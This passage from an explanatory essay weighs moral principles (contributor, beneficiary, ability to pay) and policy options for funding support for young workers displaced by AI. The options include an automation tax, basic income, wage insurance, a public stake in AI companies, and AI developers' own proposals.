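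Robert Fullinwider had already described a case that is awkward for this view in 1975. While a man is on holiday, his neighbour orders a new driveway. An enemy of the neighbour switches the instructions, and the builders pave the absent man's driveway instead. The man has gained from someone's wrongdoing, but Fullinwider thought he did not owe anyone the price of the work.

A bigger difficulty for the young workers is that Butt's principle covers only gains from injustice, and most of their loss up to 2026 looks like misfortune. Carl Knight questioned this restriction in 2013. If one person is rich because of somebody else's wrongdoing and another because of good luck, neither has earned the advantage. A victim of bad luck may also need help as much as a victim of injustice. If lucky people should help unlucky ones whether or not anyone did wrong, shareholders who gained from the AI boom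 could owe young workers something.

The ability principle divides the cost solely by what each party can spare. It protects the poor, and victims still get help when those who contributed to the harm are bankrupt or cannot be identified. Caney relies on it for harms whose cost cannot fairly fall on the people who caused them. The main objection is that it charges people who had nothing to do with the harm and gives contributors no reason to stop. For example, a surgeon who has never used AI might pay more towards the town's trainees than the accountant who replaced a trainee with software.

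### Dividing a bill of 100

Suppose an employer closes several junior posts after buying an AI system, and supporting and training the people who would have filled them would cost 100. Economists attribute 40 of this to high interest rates and 60 to the AI system. The developer and the employer split the 60 equally, because that share of the harm required both the product and the decision to use it. Taxpayers pay the other 40, because the central bank, which sets interest rates, is a public body.

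The change also produces gains of 200. The developer earns 40, the employer keeps 60 and pays 80 to its shareholders, and taxpayers save 20 through lower prices. The employer could afford to pay 50, the shareholders 150 and taxpayers 300. The developer can't afford to pay anything because it is still losing money overall.

| | Developer | Employer | Shareholders | Taxpayers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
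| Contributors pay | 30 | 30 | 0 | 40 |
| Beneficiaries pay | 20 | 30 | 40 | 10 |
| Those who are able pay | 0 | 10 | 30 | 60 |
| Average of the three | 17 | 23 | 23 | 37 |

The shareholders owe nothing under one principle and the most under another. If later research showed that AI had caused the entire loss, the contributor row would change to 50, 50, 0 and 0, but the next two rows would not change. The dispute over interest rates is therefore crucial to someone who wants contributors to pay, but much less important to others.

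In "Distributing Responsibilities" (2001), David Miller argues that no single principle gives acceptable answers in every case. He lists four connections that can make someone responsible for helping: having caused the harm, being morally at fault for it, being able to put it right, and belonging to the same community as the victims. He later added a fifth, having benefited. If only one party has any connection, that party should help, since otherwise nobody would. When different parties have different connections, Miller compares their strength and would divide the responsibility between parties whose connections are about equally strong.

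The last row of the table gives contribution, benefit and ability equal weight, but Miller offers no formula and thinks people have to judge each case, so two fair-minded people could disagree. If contribution counted for half and the others for a quarter each, the shares would be 20, 25, 17.5 and 37.5. Shareholders would pay noticeably less, while the taxpayers' share would barely change.

Miller also distinguishes immediate from final responsibility. If a driver knocks someone down, passers-by should help at once, even though the driver should bear the cost in the end. Similarly, taxpayers could fund training for young people this year, before economists agree on the causes, and the state could recover some of the money once it knows more.

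The party that receives a bill does not always bear the full cost. An employer that is charged may raise its prices, hold down wages or cut its dividend, passing some of the cost to customers, staff and shareholders. A legislature that wants a particular group to pay has to consider these reactions when it designs a tax.

### A tax on each automated position

The contributor principle leads most directly to a tax on automation. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas conclude that, of the policies they examined, only such a tax would fully correct the excessive automation in their model. In the example with ten firms, each automated position costs the sector sales worth ℓ = 0.35 of a wage. The firm that automates bears ℓ/N = 0.035 of a wage itself, and the tax charges it for the remaining ℓ(1 − 1/N) = 0.315, which falls on its rivals.

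Automating one more position still saves 0.70 of a wage, but it now costs 0.315 in tax and 0.035 in lost sales, plus a conversion cost that rises with the share already automated. The firm therefore stops automating when that share reaches 0.70 − 0.315 − 0.035 = 0.35, or 35%. A single owner of all ten firms would choose the same share, whereas competing firms choose 66.5% without the tax.

The tax would raise about 110 wages from each firm. If the government returned the money to the firms in equal sums, each firm's profit would be about 50 wages higher than with no tax. If it kept the money, each firm's profit would be about 61 wages lower than with no tax. Firms may therefore oppose the tax unless they trust the government to pay the money back.

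The government could also give the tax revenue to displaced workers. They would then spend more, so each automated position would do less damage to other firms' sales, and the tax could be lower. With the same figures, the tax would settle at about 0.22 of a wage per automated position. A displaced worker would receive this on top of the 0.30 she recovers elsewhere, and firms would automate about 46% of positions. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas warn that generous payments may give people less reason to retrain, and suggest combining them with spending on training.

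However, the tax makes contributors pay only for the sales that rival firms lose, not for the worker's own loss, which is more than twice as large. Adding her loss to the tax would stop all automation in the example, including automation that benefits customers. The figure of 0.315 is based on illustrative numbers, so it is not an estimate of what a real tax should be.

### Why a basic income leaves the incentive unchanged

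A universal basic income pays everyone the same amount whether or not they have a job. In the model, it adds a fixed sum to each firm's sales, however many positions the firm automates, so the firm still automates 66.5% of its positions. If higher sales attract new competitors, automation may even increase slightly, because each firm then bears a smaller share of the sales lost through its own automation.

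A tax on capital income, which in the model means profits, leaves the automation rate unchanged for a different reason. It reduces the gain from each profitable step but never turns it into a loss. With a 25% tax, automating a position that would have added $4,000 to a firm's profit still adds $3,000, so the firm still automates it.

Worker shareholding reduces automation slightly, because workers spend some of their share of the profits in the sector. If workers received half of all profits, the automation rate would fall from 66.5% to 65.5%, and if they received all of them, it would fall to about 63.6%. No firm would voluntarily share its profits to protect its sales, since it would get back only about five cents of each dollar it gave away.

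Scott Santens objects that this misjudges basic income because a secure income would change people's behaviour. Using the same figures, suppose the security helped displaced people retrain, so that they recovered 50% of their former pay instead of 30%. The gap between firms' actual automation rate and the rate that would maximise their joint profit would then narrow from 31.5 percentage points to 22.5. But if the same security led staff to hold out for higher wages, replacing them would save more, and firms would have a stronger reason to automate. We can't tell from the model which effect would be larger. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas see a basic income as a complement to the tax.

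A basic income should also be judged by its main purpose, which is to give people money regardless of why they have no work. It would reach a graduate whom no firm has ever hired, whereas an automation tax would help her directly only if the government spent the revenue on people like her.

### Objections to taxing automation

One drawback of the tax is lower productivity. In the ten-firm example, each firm would spend about 816 wages a year on staff, AI and conversion to produce what it could produce for about 756 without the tax, an increase of 8%. Over many years, a tax that discouraged better methods could leave everyone poorer, including the young, who will live with the results longest.

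The tax also needs a definition of automation. When Bill Gates suggested taxing robots in 2017, the economist Lawrence Summers asked why a government should single out robots when boarding-pass kiosks and word processors also save labour. So does the accountant's bookkeeping software. If the tax counts the jobs a firm has replaced, a new firm that never employed a clerk pays nothing and can undercut an older one that did. A levy on AI use avoids this problem, but it charges both the firm that uses AI to avoid hiring a trainee and the trainee who uses it to learn bookkeeping.

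Employers may also move the taxed work abroad. A company could close its support centre and buy the service from a fully automated foreign supplier. A government could tax AI services based on where the customer is, as many countries do with sales taxes, but it would then have to work out how much AI went into each imported service.

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas accept that a tax authority would have to observe how much each firm automates, and they suggest using payroll records, mandatory reports and audits of what firms buy. An inaccurate tax could still help, since in their model a tax set at half the right level would recover three quarters of the joint profit that excessive automation destroys. This supports starting with a low tax, but only where automation is excessive, and economists have not shown that it is.

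A less disputed step is to stop favouring automation in the tax system. Daron Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Pascual Restrepo estimated in 2020 that US taxes took more than 25% of the income from labour but only about 5% of the income from software and equipment. Narrowing that gap would not require defining a robot or proving that AI caused a particular loss, but it would help young people only if employers responded by hiring beginners.

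### Insurance for people who lose work

Insurance spreads a loss over everyone who might suffer it, so it can pay a victim without establishing who was at fault. In 2001 Lori Kletzer and Robert Litan proposed wage insurance, which temporarily replaces part of the lost pay when someone loses a job and has to take a lower-paid one. If a bookkeeper's pay fell from $40,000 to $30,000, a policy covering half the difference would pay her $5,000 a year. In *A detailed, affordable plan for transition insurance in the AI era*, Litan has since estimated the cost of a plan to protect workers from disruption caused by AI.

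Premiums for such insurance could come from all workers, who would then be sharing a common risk. If employers pay more when they dismiss more people, the scheme partly follows the contributor principle. In US unemployment insurance, an employer's contributions already rise with the claims of its former staff. But AI Frontiers' *We Need a New Kind of Insurance for AI Job Loss* points out that these increases are often capped, so a company that lays off very many people may not cover the full cost.

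Even without a cap, this method would miss most of the American shortfall, because a firm that stops hiring beginners doesn't dismiss anyone. It might also make the problem worse, since an employer that expects to pay if it dismisses a trainee has another reason not to hire one.

Young people are also at a disadvantage when they claim unemployment benefits. As Equitable Growth's *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era* explains, the American system insures people against losing wages, so it does not cover someone looking for her first job. Claims in 2026 have not risen in line with unemployment, which suggests that the system is also missing many people who do lose jobs. Wage insurance also excludes first-time job seekers, and the version in the US trade programme that lapsed in 2022 was open only to workers aged 50 or over.

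The Economic Policy Institute's *A pro-worker AI policy playbook* recommends helping people who lose a job for any reason, which removes the need to prove that AI was the cause. Equitable Growth's *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation*, published in November 2026, argues that uncertainty about the pace and size of AI's effects does not excuse failing to help workers now. Elsewhere, Equitable Growth calls for stronger social insurance and includes people entering the labour market among those who need support while they search or retrain. Hertel-Fernandez (2026), in *Solidarity Insurance for AI*, proposes that unions run both unemployment benefits and retraining. His proposal mainly concerns who delivers the help and how to strengthen unions, but it could bring young people into contact with organisations that now mostly represent established staff.

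Solon and Gramm oppose new programmes of this kind, arguing that earlier attempts to ease people into new jobs did little to help them and raised costs for everyone else. The record of Trade Adjustment Assistance partly supports their view, but wage insurance has done better in at least one American study, which found that it paid for itself because people returned to work sooner, claimed fewer benefits and paid more tax. Trials of wage insurance in Canada and Germany were less encouraging.

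### Public stakes in AI companies

Public ownership is the clearest current example of charging beneficiaries. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) describes a bill by Senator Bernie Sanders that would impose a one-time 50% tax on AI companies with annual sales above $200 million. The companies would pay in shares, which would go into a public fund. Companies with other businesses would have to separate them from their AI operations so that only the AI operations were taxed.

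The fund would pay dividends to the public and could also spend on education, health care and housing. Sanders estimated that the first payments would be about $1,000 per person a year. For roughly 340 million people, that comes to $340 billion a year. The bill allows the fund to spend 5% of its average market value each year, so its half of the companies would have to be worth $6.8 trillion, and both halves together twice that. The fund could not sell its shares, so the money would have to come from company dividends. Since private shareholders would own the other half, the companies would need to pay out $680 billion a year. Sanders acknowledged that many AI companies do not yet make a profit.

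He mainly argues that AI companies built AI on humanity's collective knowledge, so humanity should share the wealth (Garekar, 2026, *AI job losses, the scramble for answers in America*). This argument does not depend on the companies having caused a loss, so a student who wrote something useful online could have a claim even if AI later helped her find a job. Nobody would have to prove a loss, and people who were never hired would receive the same payment as everyone else. But $1,000 would replace only 2.5% of a $40,000 salary. Employers that saved wages by using AI would pay nothing unless they were large AI companies.

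Sam Altman of OpenAI has suggested a much smaller public stake of 5% in each leading AI company, according to *OpenAI wants to give us 5% of its success*, a critical response to the idea. Under the assumptions behind Sanders's figure, a stake a tenth as large would pay about $100 per person. The critic also objects that a government with shares in AI companies would earn more when they sell more, including to employers that want fewer staff. Sanders's fund would have the same financial interest, but he wants its seven-member board to use its voting power to block decisions that could cause widespread job losses.

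President Trump has also spoken of giving the public a stake in the AI industry. But public ownership would not ensure that young workers benefit. According to Fortune (2026), income from the US government's existing shareholdings goes back to the government with no specified use, and no current rule would direct income from AI shares to people AI has harmed.

### What AI developers propose

In June, Anthropic (2026) proposed policies for different levels of US unemployment. At about 5%, it recommends investment accounts for all Americans, which could be funded partly with equity in AI companies, with priority for groups such as young adults entering the workforce. It also supports government-funded wage insurance and tax credits for employers that move staff to new roles instead of dismissing them. It concedes that the accounts would grow too slowly to cushion near-term losses and that the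 tax credits could prop up unproductive firms.

At about 10% unemployment, Anthropic would extend unemployment benefits and add monthly payments for people who have used up those benefits and for new entrants who can show that they have searched for work without success. A graduate whom nobody has hired could receive these payments without proving that AI was the reason. But the unemployment rate is a poor trigger for cases like hers. If a million young people failed to find a first job, unemployment in a workforce of about 170 million would rise by only 0.6 percentage points, and by less if some of them stopped looking. A trigger based on hiring into first jobs would respond sooner.

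Anthropic discusses new sources of tax revenue, including higher capital gains taxes and levies on AI use, only for a scenario in which unemployment exceeds its historical peaks. It describes them as candidates for research and does not yet advocate any of them. It says it is willing to pay its fair share and that companies with transformative profits must ensure that others share in them. Until unemployment reaches that level, taxpayers would fund most of its programme, which is convenient for a company that sells AI. That is a reason to ask for a commitment that begins earlier, though it does not make the policies bad.

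OpenAI's proposals, published in April, include a public wealth fund that would give every citizen a stake in AI-driven growth. The Next Web's *OpenAI calls for robot taxes, a public wealth fund* (2026) also lists safety nets that would start automatically. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) calls the company's ideas "intentionally early and exploratory", so they do not commit it to paying anything. Google has endorsed eight bipartisan proposals, including tax credits for training and better data on AI's effects on work, according to The Job's *Economic Stabilizers*. These tax credits leave the cost with taxpayers.

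Taxpayers may be better able to afford the cost of helping people who lose out if AI makes the economy grow faster. *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026) examines a scenario in which the US economy is 16% larger after thirty years than it would otherwise have been, and federal debt is lower by 39% of GDP. But 30 of those 39 points come from public spending growing more slowly than the economy, so much of the improvement would disappear if Congress spent more to help those people. In the paper's most disruptive scenario, all the extra income goes to owners of capital in the richest fifth of the population, so a government that relied on taxing wages would not tax it.

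### Comparing the proposals

| Proposal | Who pays | Must anyone prove that AI caused a loss? | Does it reach people who were never hired? | Status in the US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automation tax | Firms that automate | No, but someone must measure automation | Only if the government spends the revenue on them | Economists' proposal |
| Wage insurance | Taxpayers, in Anthropic's version | No, but the worker must have lost a job | No | Version for older workers lapsed |
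| Unemployment insurance | Mainly employers | No | Generally not | Law, with proposals to extend it |
| Payments to unsuccessful job seekers | Not specified, probably taxpayers | No | Yes | Anthropic's proposal |
| 50% public stake | Owners of large AI companies | No | Yes, but with a small payment | Bill in Congress, unlikely to pass |
| Investment accounts | Taxpayers and perhaps AI companies | No | Yes, in Anthropic's version | Law for some newborns only |

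Congress has not enacted an automation tax, a public stake of the kind Sanders wants or an insurance scheme designed for AI. The accounts for newborns come from a 2025 law that had nothing to do with compensating workers. Most of the proposals don't require proof of what caused an individual's loss. That suits this case, because nobody can identify the people who would have been hired.

A legislature can also decide how to raise the money separately from how to spend it. It could tax capital gains, because shareholders have benefited, and spend the revenue on anyone who has left education and cannot find a first job. A $10,000 training grant for each of 500,000 young people would cost $5 billion a year. That is less than 2% of the cost of sending every American $1,000, and each recipient would get ten times as much.
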